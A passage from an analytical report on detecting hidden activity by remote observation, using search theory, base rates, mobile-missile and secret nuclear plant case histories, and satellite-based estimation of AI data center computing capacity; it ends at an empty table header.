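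Attempts with different detection probabilities can also be combined. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide to planning rescues at sea, describes an area searched twice, with detection probabilities of 60 and 70 percent. The probability that both searches miss the object is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the probability that at least one detects it is 88 percent. An analyst can combine an optical image and a thermal one in the same way if they fail for unrelated reasons.

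### When the timing is not random

The detection formula assumes that every attempt has a fresh 10 percent chance of catching the activity. Many optical satellites, however, pass over a given place at about the same time of day. Suppose the trucks are visible for the same 2.4 hours every day, a duty cycle of 10 percent, and the satellite always passes at 10:30 in the morning. Sixty attempts will all miss the trucks if they come only at night, while a dozen are almost certain to catch them if they are there at 10:30. If the analyst doesn't know the trucks' schedule, the chance that they are visible at 10:30 is about 10 percent, so the overall detection probability can't exceed about 10 percent, however many images the satellite takes. The formula would give 98 percent for 60 attempts. Adding satellites that pass at other hours would help far more than taking more images with the same one.

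Activity that comes in long bursts causes a similar problem. A site that works for five weeks and is idle for the rest of the year also has a duty cycle of about 10 percent. Twelve attempts within one week would probably all fall in the idle period. If the analyst spreads them evenly over the year, at least one falls in the busy period, and the detection probability is about 65 percent, compared with 52 percent for random timing. Morse found the same advantage for regular search over an area. If a searcher would always notice a stationary target at close range and has enough effort to cover the area exactly once, a perfectly regular sweep is certain to find the target, while a random search finds it 63 percent of the time.

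Detection is less likely if the observed party reacts. Suppose it knows when satellites pass and stops visible work during nine out of ten passes. The trucks are still there almost as often as before, but each attempt's chance of success falls from 6 to 0.6 percent, and the probability of detecting the activity in 60 attempts is only 30 percent. An analyst who sees nothing and does not know about the reaction would still think that probability was 98 percent. Morse treats the search for an active evader as a separate problem, and wrote in 1974 that its theory was just beginning and had yet to be put to practical use.

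### More images, more sightings

Suppose an analyst saw trucks in 3 of 20 images last year and in 9 of 60 this year. The number of sightings tripled, but the rate was 15 percent in both years, so these figures are not evidence of more traffic. To calculate the rate, the analyst must also count the images without trucks, 17 last year and 51 this year.

A larger sample makes the rate more certain. If trucks appear in 3 of 20 looks, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3 to 38 percent. If they appear in 9 of 60, it runs from about 7 to 27 percent. Even large changes are therefore hard to confirm against a short baseline. If trucks had appeared in 18 of this year's 60 looks, the rate would have doubled from 15 to 30 percent, but with only 20 earlier looks for comparison, chance could easily produce that difference.

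The number of sightings per image is a fair measure of traffic only if the images are comparable. If sharper images let analysts recognize trucks in 60 percent of cases instead of 30 percent, the rate of sightings doubles even if traffic stays the same. Tips can also raise the rate, because an agency that orders images whenever an informant reports a convoy will see more convoys per image than one that photographs the site every Monday.

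More frequent imaging can also make an activity seem to spread. Suppose ordinary tankers are visible 5 percent of the time at each of 100 depots. With two looks per depot, analysts would see a tanker at about 10 of them. With 20 looks, they would see one at about 64, even though tanker traffic had not changed. The agencies that increased their imaging of Iraq in 2002 faced both effects.

### What ecologists do about missed sightings

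Ecologists who survey wildlife have a similar problem. They visit each of many sites a few times, and may never see an animal that lives there. In *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) proposed a way to estimate how many sites the animal actually occupies. They object to using raw counts as an index, since a count may change by chance or because the animals have become easier or harder to detect.

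Their occupancy model has two unknowns: the share of sites that are occupied, ψ, and the chance p of detecting the animal on one visit to an occupied site. Suppose observers visit a site five times and detect the animal on the second and fourth visits. The site must be occupied, and the probability of this record is ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p). Five empty visits have two possible explanations. The animal may be there and have escaped notice every time, or the site may be vacant, so the probability of that record is

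ψ(1 − p)^5 + (1 − ψ)

The method multiplies these probabilities across all sites and finds the values of ψ and p that make the actual records most probable. Repeat detections provide the information about p. If observers find the animal on almost every visit to the sites where they find it at all, they have probably missed few occupied sites, but they have probably missed many if most sites with any detections have only one.

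The same reasoning works for yards. Suppose a satellite photographs each of 100 yards four times, and repeat sightings indicate that tankers are visible in 30 percent of the images of yards that use them. Four images would reveal tankers at about 76 percent of those yards. If analysts see tankers at 38 yards, the best estimate is that about 50 use them.

MacKenzie and colleagues tried the method on records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads at wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34 percent, but the researchers estimated that the toads were present at 49 percent, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Volunteers heard spring peepers, which are small frogs, at 83 percent of sites. The estimate for them was only slightly higher, at 85 percent, because the volunteers would probably have heard them at almost any site where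 they were present.

In simulations with five or more visits per site, the method gave good estimates when p was at least 0.3. With two visits, p had to be at least 0.5. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when p is below 0.15, there are fewer than seven visits, and the model estimates that nearly every site is occupied, because it is then hard to distinguish vacant sites from occupied ones that were missed. In the satellite example, the chance of detection per attempt was 0.06, so a handful of images per yard would reveal little about how many yards host such an activity.

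The model also assumes that observers never record an animal that is absent, which is mostly reasonable for someone who knows the call of a toad. An image of a tanker is equally good evidence that a yard uses tankers, so the model could estimate the share of yards that use them, but not the share that host production, because tankers also visit yards without production. Miller et al. (2011) noted in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* that ecologists had paid much more attention to missed animals than to false detections. Small error rates add up over repeated visits. If analysts wrongly see signs of production in 1 percent of looks at yards without it, ten looks will produce at least one false sighting at almost 10 percent of those yards, and a model that assumes no false sightings will count them all as production sites.

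### Rare targets and false alarms

False alarms are most troublesome when the target is rare. Suppose 10 of a country's 10,000 industrial yards host secret production, and a screening method detects 90 percent of those sites but wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. It will flag 9 real sites and about 100 innocent yards, so the chance that a flagged yard hosts secret production is only about 8 percent. The chance is this low because the prior odds are only 1 to 999, even though a flag's likelihood ratio of 90 is far better than the tanker's.

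People often overlook the base rate. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes an experiment about a fighter plane that attacks an American reconnaissance mission during the Vietnam War. The American pilot identifies the attacker as Cambodian, and tests show that he identifies such planes correctly 80 percent of the time. In that area, 85 percent of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15 percent are Cambodian. Asked how likely it is that the attacker was Cambodian, people commonly answer 80 percent, which ignores that most fighters in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones, so only 12 of his 29 Cambodian identifications, or 41 percent, would be right.

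Additional looks produce more false alarms as well as more detections. The table below uses the earlier 6 percent chance of detection per attempt for each of the 10 real sites, and a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per attempt for each innocent yard. It treats all attempts as independent.

| Rule for flagging a yard | Real sites flagged, out of 10 | Innocent yards flagged, out of 9,990 | Chance that a flagged yard is real |
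|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 suspicious look in 12 | 5.2 | 1,135 | 0.5% |
| At least 2 suspicious looks in 12 | 1.6 | 62 | 2.5% |

The stricter rule removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but also most of the real sites. Neither list would justify accusing a particular yard, but an agency could use either one to decide where to look more closely.

A follow-up with a different kind of evidence is usually better than more of the same kind. If analysts check the 109 yards from the original screening with a sensor that is also 90 percent sensitive and flags 1 percent of innocent yards, about 8 real sites and 1 innocent yard remain. The chance that a remaining yard is real rises to 89 percent. This figure assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. If the screening flagged innocent yards because they had generators and warm roofs, a thermal image would flag many of the same yards.

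Follow-ups also take time away from the search. Morse gives the example of someone looking for a book on large shelves who keeps stopping to check titles that look right from a distance. He assumes that false alarms slow the search without changing the form of the detection formula. The Coast Guard separates detection, which is noticing that something is there, from recognition, which is working out what it is. In sea rescue, recognition often requires someone to inspect each object by eye, which is one reason crews still rely more on human eyes than on electronic sensors.

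### A search that finds nothing

Suppose again that the chance of secret production at a yard is 10 percent, and that 12 attempts, with a combined detection probability of 52 percent, find no sign of it. Out of 1,000 such yards, 100 would host production, and the search would miss it at 48 of them. The other 900 would also appear empty. The remaining suspicion is therefore 48 in 948, or about 5 percent. In general, if the suspicion is s before a search with detection probability D, then after a search that finds nothing it is

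s(1 − D) / (1 − sD)

The numerator is the probability that the activity exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the total probability of finding nothing. An empty search multiplies the odds that the activity exists by 1 − D. The formula leaves out false alarms, so it applies when analysts have checked and dismissed any false leads.

| Suspicion before the search | After 12 empty attempts | After 60 empty attempts |
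|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% |

The same search can therefore reassure one person and leave another almost as worried as before. The occupancy model gives the same result, as the probability that a site is occupied when no visit to it produced a detection. Landcare Research, which studies pest control in New Zealand, similarly uses search theory to calculate how much searching without a detection is needed to reach a chosen level of confidence that a pest is gone. In the yard example, it would take 39 attempts without a detection to reduce a suspicion of 10 percent to below 1 percent.

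The Coast Guard's guide has a similar calculation that is easy to misread. In its example, an area has a 60 percent chance of containing a missing object. After an unsuccessful search with a detection probability of 75 percent, this falls to 15 percent, because the search had a 45 percent chance of finding the object. But the remaining probabilities, 15 percent for the searched area and 40 percent for elsewhere, add up to only 55 percent. The chance that the object is in the searched area is therefore 15/55, or 27 percent. The guide's figure is convenient for deciding where to search next, but an analyst asking whether an activity exists at all needs the adjusted one.

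An empty search can never increase the suspicion, because D cannot be less than zero. If the activity is perfectly hidden, D is zero and the suspicion stays the same. But an empty search can change which kind of activity is more likely. Suppose the initial 10 percent consists of an 8 percent chance of ordinary production, which 60 attempts would detect with a probability of 98 percent, and a 2 percent chance of production so well concealed that no image would reveal it. After 60 empty attempts, the total suspicion is 2.4 percent, and about nine-tenths of it is for the concealed version. The analyst can reasonably say that production, if it exists, is probably well hidden, but its existence has become less likely. The CIA confused these two conclusions when it claimed that fruitless inspections showed how well Iraq had hidden its mobile laboratories.

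According to Heuer, expected evidence may be missing because the event did not happen, it is not normally observable, someone is concealing it, or nobody looked. An analyst has to consider all four possibilities to estimate D, and an error in D affects the result. If the chance of success per attempt were 2 percent instead of 6, then 60 empty attempts would reduce a 10 percent suspicion to 3.2 percent, more than ten times the 0.3 percent in the table.

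*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) is about this gap between searchers' believed and true chances of detection. It proves that if a search plan for a stationary target is optimal under the searcher's beliefs, its true detection probability approaches one as search time goes to infinity. That is little help to an analyst who must report within a year. The Coast Guard advises planners to review all the clues when a search that should almost certainly have succeeded has not, because the searchers may be looking in the wrong place.

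### When the target moves between looks

These calculations become harder if the activity can move, partly because an analyst may count the same equipment more than once. If five trailers spend a week in each of four yards, a satellite that images every yard once a week can record 20 trailer sightings at four sites in a month. An analyst who adds them up will report a program four times its real size. If the satellite images only one yard a week, it may record the same trailers every time or miss them every time.

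To correct for double counting, the analyst would have to recognize individual trailers. Suppose a trailer disappears from one yard and a similar one appears in another a week later. If there are 500 other trailers in the district and 1 in 50 looks the same from above, about 10 of them match. If each of these was as likely as the missing trailer to have gone to the second yard, the chance that the two sightings are of the same trailer is about 1 in 11. A distinctive roof repair or an unbroken series of images would improve that chance.

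Movement also violates the occupancy model's assumption that each site stays either occupied or vacant throughout the survey. *Applied Raptor Ecology* gives the example of birds that leave or become harder to see because their nest fails after the early visits. Observers find nothing on later visits, so the model underestimates how easy birds are to detect. It therefore overestimates how many other birds the observers missed and how many sites are occupied. A trailer that leaves halfway through a series of images would have the same effect.

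MacKenzie and colleagues suggest grouping surveys into short periods when nothing is likely to move, separated by longer gaps in which sites may change. A later model, in *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction*, estimates how often sites become occupied or vacant between these periods. For trailers that stay for a month, this could mean taking four images within one week and repeating this every month. For a trailer that stays for two days, all four images would have to be taken within those two days.

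A search that finds nothing in an area is also less informative if the target can enter the area afterward. Morse calculated the probability of detecting a target when a searcher covers a square area perfectly while the target moves around and may leave. The probability is 100 percent for a stationary target, 88 percent for a slow one, and 67 percent for the fastest one he considered.

If the analyst knows where the target was at a certain time, starting the search quickly matters most. The area where a truck could be grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, while the area searched grows only in proportion to the time spent searching. Morse shows that the searched share of the possible area peaks when the search has lasted as long as the delay before it began. A search for a truck last seen two hours ago therefore reaches its peak share after another two hours, and the share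 falls from then on. The peak is inversely proportional to the delay, so a search that starts after one hour can reach twice the share of one that starts after two.

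## How well have mobile missiles and secret nuclear plants been found?

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds, ballistic missiles based on a Soviet design, at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The launchers were trucks that parked, fired and drove away. The US-led coalition controlled the air over the launch areas, and its pilots saw many of the launches. Yet the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official study of the air campaign, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

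### The Scud hunt

Before the 1991 Gulf War, planners knew the positions of Iraq's 28 or so fixed launchers and assumed it would fire from those first. If Iraq switched to mobile launchers, they expected the crews to need several hours to prepare, as Soviet crews did on exercises in central Europe, and to reveal themselves while doing so. They did not expect decoys to matter much. Iraq never used the fixed launchers. Its mobile crews prepared far more quickly than expected, sent few radio or radar signals before firing, and placed decoys in the launch areas.

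Most of the launchers had probably left their main bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the bombing began. Analysts noticed that vehicles were missing from known bases but could not find them. They mostly reported each disappearance as a small, separate change, so the planners did not realize that the whole force was dispersing.

Coalition aircraft made about 1,460 strikes against Iraq's missile forces. Nearly half hit fixed sites, or culverts and overpasses where a launcher might hide, and about 30 percent hit factories and other infrastructure. Only about 215, or 15 percent, targeted what pilots took to be mobile launchers. On roughly 1,000 other flights, pilots looking for Scuds found none and bombed something else. Counting these flights largely explains the higher totals in other accounts, such as the 2,493 sorties in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War,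 Round Two*.

Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another 9 to 11. US intelligence estimated that Iraq had only about 35, so these claims should have raised doubts at the time. After the war, Iraq declared 19 to the United Nations, whose inspectors destroyed ten and confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the other nine. If the prewar estimate was right, about 16 launchers are unaccounted for, and Iraq may have lost some of them in the war or kept them hidden. The US Air Force survey concluded that the coalition may have destroyed a handful. According to Time, the Pentagon's spokesman conceded that the damage "was less than we previously thought."

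The pilots had usually hit something, but it was often a decoy or a tanker truck. On January 30, 1991, US commanders showed reporters a video from an F-15E fighter-bomber as proof that the aircraft had destroyed at least three launchers and possibly seven. According to the survey, the vehicles were far more likely to have been commercial fuel trucks. UN observers on the ground could not tell the best decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

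Iraq's Scud launchers were hard to find partly because they could move away quickly after firing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* cites a Pentagon estimate that a launcher could be five miles away ten minutes after firing, which left an aircraft with 78 square miles to search. Launchers also looked much like any other truck on radar and infrared screens, so even knowing the launch point to within a square mile was generally not enough. In trials in late 1990, the U.S. Air Force gave aircrews the exact coordinates of a real Scud launcher, but at night it was still "virtually impossible to find," especially when the missile was not raised. More than 80 percent of Iraq's launches took place at night. Patrolling crews saw 42 launches but could rarely locate the launcher well enough to attack it.

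The hunt may still have hampered Iraq's launches. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week and 55 in the remaining 36 days, so the average fell from 4.7 a day to 1.5. According to the survey, the patrols plausibly caused much of this drop, although launches increased again toward the end of the war. A satellite that only takes pictures would not put launch crews under the same pressure.

### How START made launchers countable

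On July 31, 1991, five months after the Gulf War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). It covered a far more dangerous kind of mobile missile, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and allowed each side no more than 1,100 warheads on mobile launchers. To enforce that limit, each side had to know how many launchers the other had, which the treaty made possible by regulating launchers from the factory onward.

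The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* counted a mobile launcher from when it first left its production plant. It counted each launch canister, the tube that holds the missile, as containing a missile once it left the plant that loaded it. The treaty also required new types of launcher to be distinguishable from existing ones, and it allowed permanent monitoring at the gates and along the perimeters of missile assembly plants. According to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, the United States could monitor Votkinsk, where the Soviets assembled the road-mobile SS-25, and Pavlograd, where they assembled the SS-24, and the Soviets could monitor a Thiokol plant in the United States.

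Each side then had to report what happened to its missiles. The U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* required each notice of a change to give the number and type of items, the place and the date. Notices about mobile missiles also had to include data from each missile's unique identifier.

The treaty also required road-mobile launchers to be based in restricted areas of no more than 5 square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. These areas lay within deployment areas of up to 125,000 square kilometers. Launchers could leave for routine movements, relocations or dispersals, so the other side could not expect to see every launcher in its restricted area every day. But seven times a year, according to the Heritage Foundation, either side could choose bases and ask the other to display its mobile launchers there in the open. It could ask for more displays after a large dispersal.

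These rules were effective because each could be checked against the others. If monitors have counted 300 missiles leaving a factory, and records show that 40 of them no longer exist, the missiles at declared locations must add up to 260. If a base is supposed to have nine launchers, nine should appear when the other side asks for a display. Hiding a tenth would require a missile that had bypassed the monitored gate, or a false record that one had been destroyed.

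The rules also made satellite images much easier to interpret. In Iraq, analysts had to find a launcher somewhere in a desert and tell it from a fuel truck. Under START, they knew which 5 square kilometers to search, an area that fit into one sharp radar image, and the owner had to bring the launchers into view. If an image showed 11 launchers in a restricted area, that was a violation, whatever they were doing there.

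A secret factory would have defeated part of this system, because its missiles would never have passed a monitored gate. Baker found no known major failures in START or in the strongest verification systems for other nuclear agreements. He counted at most a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which the systems detected. This is a good record, but it would not include any violations that went undetected.

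START expired in December 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* lists the monitoring of mobile missiles among the main differences between START and its successor, New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010. According to the Russian think tank PIR Center (2021), the United States first wanted to keep monitoring around factories, but Russia saw no value in it because it did not help verify any specific provision of the new treaty. New START kept unique identifiers, notifications and inspections, but dropped permanent monitoring at the factories. START's most effective measures could therefore last only as long as the country under observation consented to them.

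### Can satellites track launchers without such rules?

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. On this view, the failure in Iraq is a poor guide to the present, because the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can collect a wider range of signals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that a nuclear missile on the move needs guards with their own vehicles and usually a separate warhead crew, all of whom have to communicate. Searchers can therefore look for the whole convoy, which is more distinctive than a single truck.

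*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that, on average, it is light and clear enough over land for optical satellites about 30 percent of the time. In its analysis of hourly weather data for 2021, four US submarine and bomber bases would all have been visible at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.7 percent. If each base were visible 30 percent of the time independently of the others, the figure would be 0.8 percent. Optical satellites could therefore be overhead constantly and still hardly ever see a whole nuclear force at once.

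Radar does not have this problem, but continuous coverage requires many satellites. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 study by the Congressional Budget Office of satellites designed to track mobile missile launchers:

| Radar satellites | Resolution | Share of time they could image a given area |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 m | 20–40% |
| 88 | 1 m | 75% |
| 300 | 0.1 m | 75% |

The 21 satellites would have taken an average of seven minutes to respond to a request for an image. In that time, a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour could have reached any point in a circle of about 150 square kilometers.

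The same satellites could have looked for movement. Moving-target radar detects motion by the slight change it causes in an echo's frequency, which is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a much larger change. Under the most optimistic assumptions, the 21 satellites could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time. But this method can't detect a truck once it parks, and an analyst who loses sight of the truck may not know which one to follow when traffic starts again.

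Cost was the main obstacle in 2007. The 21 satellites would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. ICEYE's small radar satellites cost only $5–10 million each, but Fetter and Sankaran say each covers roughly a hundredth as much area per orbit as one of the larger satellites would. Matching the coverage of the 21 would take about 2,100 small satellites, costing roughly $10–21 billion before launch and operation. A major power could afford this, though it is expensive, and Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of such satellites could provide persistent coverage. Lieber and Press's case is strongest on this point, because the supply of images is no longer a fixed limit.

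Identifying the launchers is harder. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary semi-trailer truck. Fetter and Sankaran say that nobody could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other trucks on Soviet highways, even in the sharpest satellite images. Computers could now pick out launchers that look different from ordinary trucks, but launchers are so rare that false alarms would still be a problem. An algorithm that mistook only one truck in a thousand for a launcher would flag hundreds of ordinary trucks. The owner might also save its best disguises for wartime, so nobody could be sure in peacetime how well the algorithm would work in a war.

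Reports of wartime success still need checking on the ground. During its war with Iran in June 2025, Israel's military said it had put about half of Iran's missile launchers out of action. Israeli aircraft met little opposition and had far better sensors than the aircraft used in 1991, but the figure came from the attacker, as the Scud claims did, and shows only what Israel believed it had hit.

The debate over mobile missiles is mostly about whether one country could destroy another's nuclear force in a surprise attack. The attacker would have to locate nearly every launcher at almost the same time, since missing ten out of a hundred could be catastrophic. Someone verifying a ban would need to find only one launcher and could take months, so they might detect a force that is safe from attack. But they would have to identify the launcher with much more certainty than the pilots over Iraq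 could.

### Small buildings, modest power

The 1991 Gulf War suggests that secret nuclear plants can be hard to find even though, unlike mobile missiles, they stay in one place. When the bombing began, the coalition's target list included only two Iraqi nuclear sites. By the end of the war it had eight, of which the Defense Intelligence Agency rated five destroyed and two damaged. UN inspectors later uncovered 21 facilities. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, coalition aircraft had bombed one of the most important, the uranium enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat, believing it was part of the missile program.

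Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe enrichment as much easier to observe than bomb assembly, which can take place in small laboratories. How much easier depends on the enrichment method. Gaseous diffusion, which the United States used in the 1940s, needed enormous plants. The main building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was a U with arms about 800 meters long. Iraq mainly used electromagnetic separation, which also consumes a lot of power. Gas centrifuges, tall thin cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed, need much less space and power.

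By a rough calculation, a centrifuge plant that could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one simple bomb in a year would fit in a hall smaller than a football field. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the unit specialists use to measure enrichment. Iran's first type of centrifuge provides about one unit a year, so the plant would need about 5,000 of them. The estimate of the hall's size assumes that each machine takes up one square meter, including its pipes and a share of the aisles. Starting with uranium already enriched for power reactors would cut the work by more than half.

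If the plant used 200 kilowatt-hours per unit, several times what modern centrifuges need, it would use a million kilowatt-hours a year. That averages about 115 kilowatts, roughly as much as one rack of Nvidia's recent AI servers. Gaseous diffusion would need about 12 times as much energy for the same work.

The heat is also hard to identify. If all 115 kilowatts escaped evenly through a roof of 5,000 square meters, each square meter would emit a little over 20 watts. On a calm night, that would warm the roof by perhaps two degrees Celsius, close to the smallest difference the first HotSat satellite could distinguish. The same heat could also melt several centimeters of fresh snow a day. But a poorly insulated workshop heated for its staff could lose just as much. Allison and Herzog note that thermal satellites can reveal heat from enrichment plants and that combining thermal images with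 AI has shown early promise, but they say automatic detection remains difficult because countries disguise such signs.

### Kumchang-ri, Fordow and Kangson

In August 1998, the New York Times reported that US intelligence had found a large underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. Satellites had photographed thousands of people at work on a mountainside about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear center. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program at Yongbyon, so officials feared that it was building a new reactor or plutonium extraction plant at the underground site. The images showed a major excavation, but that was weak evidence of a nuclear purpose because North Korea had long put military facilities underground.

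After months of negotiation, North Korea let a US team visit in May 1999. The team found a large, unfinished and mostly empty system of tunnels. The tunnels' shape was better evidence than their emptiness, because North Korea had had nine months to remove equipment but could not easily have changed the shape in that time. The State Department concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium. A second visit in May 2000 found no significant change. The visits settled the main suspicion but did not establish what North Korea had meant to do with the tunnels.

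At Fordow, by contrast, the suspicion proved correct. On September 25, 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days earlier, Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, about a new plant without giving its location. US officials said they had been watching the site for several years, but that it could have had other uses in its early stages. They have not published all the intelligence that changed their minds, so outsiders cannot judge how much of it came from images.

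IAEA inspectors visited in October 2009 and found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, none of which Iran had yet installed. Iran's declaration and the inspection established the plant's purpose. Iran said it had started building the plant in the second half of 2007, but commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The images were good evidence of when people had dug there, but they could not show whether the first tunnels had been intended for centrifuges, which Iran denied.

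The purpose of Kangson, a site on the edge of Pyongyang, has been harder to establish. In 2018, journalists and researchers publicly identified a hall there, roughly 50 by 110 meters, as a suspected enrichment plant. North Korea had built it in the early 2000s, and US intelligence reportedly already suspected it. The public evidence from images included the building's size, a security wall and a roof that stayed free of snow when other roofs were covered. But many kinds of heated factory would have such a roof, so seeing it again the next winter was little further evidence of enrichment.

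Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, argued in 2020 that the site looked more like a factory making centrifuge parts than a place where centrifuges ran. His objection was reasonable, because both kinds of plant would have similar buildings, workers and guards. A parts factory could also explain why intelligence agencies had connected the site with enrichment.

In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, walking through a hall full of centrifuges. The reports did not give the hall's location, but analysts could compare its interior with the buildings at Kangson and Yongbyon. By March 2025, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, was referring to undeclared enrichment facilities at both places. The case for enrichment at Kangson is therefore considerably stronger than in 2020. But IAEA inspectors have not worked in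 North Korea since 2009, and none has entered the hall.

### When did remote observation work?

Remote observation was most reliable when analysts had plenty of time and a narrow question to answer. Fordow took years to build, and analysts could check the dates Iran gave against old images because excavation leaves lasting traces. A Scud launcher was in the open for only minutes. Rules can offset some of the difficulty of monitoring mobile launchers, as START did by requiring them to return to known places and be displayed on request. With both Fordow and START, analysts also knew where to look.

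Images were much less useful for deciding what a building or vehicle was for. Analysts could see the tunnels at Kumchang-ri and the hall at Kangson very well, but years of further images might not have settled what either was for. Ground access settled the question at Kumchang-ri, and photographs from inside a centrifuge hall changed the debate over Kangson. Baker describes a similar division of labor in nuclear inspections, where national intelligence agencies use satellites and spies to provide tips about suspect sites, and international inspectors then investigate them.

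It is hard to say how often this process misses a secret plant, because a plant that stays hidden leaves no published case. Some discoveries also go unpublished, since governments may watch a site for years without announcing it, as they did at Fordow. Allison and Herzog report a consensus that detection still has a meaningful advantage over concealment. Their model starts with detection at 50 and concealment at 20, but they chose these scores to represent the consensus and did not measure them. Baker found that inspections focused on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in each case someone discovered the program, or the country abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.

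Iraq is a rare case in which inspectors later had enough access to find most of what the search had missed. Planners had known that some of the missed buildings existed, but not what they were for. The coalition's first list included 2 of the 21 sites, which shows how incomplete a list of suspected sites can be, even for a country that the United States was preparing to bomb. That figure cannot be used as a general detection rate, because it comes from one country and from a time when satellites were much less capable.

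## What does imagery show about a known data center?

Unlike at Kumchang-ri or Kangson, analysts usually learn the purpose of a known data center first, from a press release, a permit or a news report. They then use images to work out the site's size, how fast it is growing and whether it is running. Much of the public work comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a database of large AI data centers. The Federation of American Scientists took a similar approach to two sites in its 2026 study. That study is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's work, because its author had helped annotate images for the database.

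### What stands around the hall

The chips sit in one or more large halls, usually with flat, pale roofs. From above, each hall looks much like a warehouse, so analysts identify it mainly by the equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. A warehouse has trucks and loading docks but needs little of this equipment. Each feature is weak evidence alone, because a cold store has large cooling units, a hospital has backup generators, and many factories have their own substation.

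Cooling equipment is the most informative of the three, because AI chips produce a lot of heat in a small space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Indoor fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the room.

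Operators have two common ways to release the heat outdoors. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration unit that draws outside air over its hot coils. From above, it looks like a box or container with a grid of small fans. A water-cooled chiller usually sits indoors and sends the heat to a cooling tower outside, where some of the water evaporates. Cooling towers stand in rectangular blocks and have much larger fans, several feet across.

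The electrical equipment is also fairly distinctive. In the United States, a substation is typically an open gray lot with transformers and steel frames, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building. Gas turbines have exhaust stacks that look like circles from above. Backup generators are smaller, thinner boxes in rows beside the hall, with no visible fans. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the arrangement varies between companies and countries. A site that gets its electricity from a distant power plant will have no turbines, and a neighboring substation may serve other customers.

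These features work best when analysts already know roughly where to look. Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county until it noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. It then found that the buildings there matched an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana.

### From fans to chips

To estimate a site's computing capacity, Epoch AI starts with its cooling. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space each unit takes up. They generally need images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better to count the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The next step converts heat into electricity:

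IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw. The division by a cooling overhead is necessary because some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a factor that covers cooling and other needs. It assumes 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. The number of chips follows from the IT power:

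number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the power drawn by memory, ordinary processors, networking and other equipment besides the AI chips. Finally, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and divides by the speed of an H100 to get H100e.

Suppose a hypothetical site has 100 chillers that can each remove 1.5 megawatts (MW) of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.2. Its IT power is then 125 MW. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt and the combined overhead is 1.74, the site can hold about 72,000 chips. That is 180,000 H100e if each chip is as fast as 2.5 H100s, but 72,000 H100e if each is only as fast as one, and the images would look the same in both cases.

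Sometimes the type of chip is public. More often, Epoch AI infers it from who owns the site and which chips that company received about three months before the site opened. The choice of chip matters a great deal, as Epoch AI's estimates for the five sites with the most IT power show:

| Site | IT power | Compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
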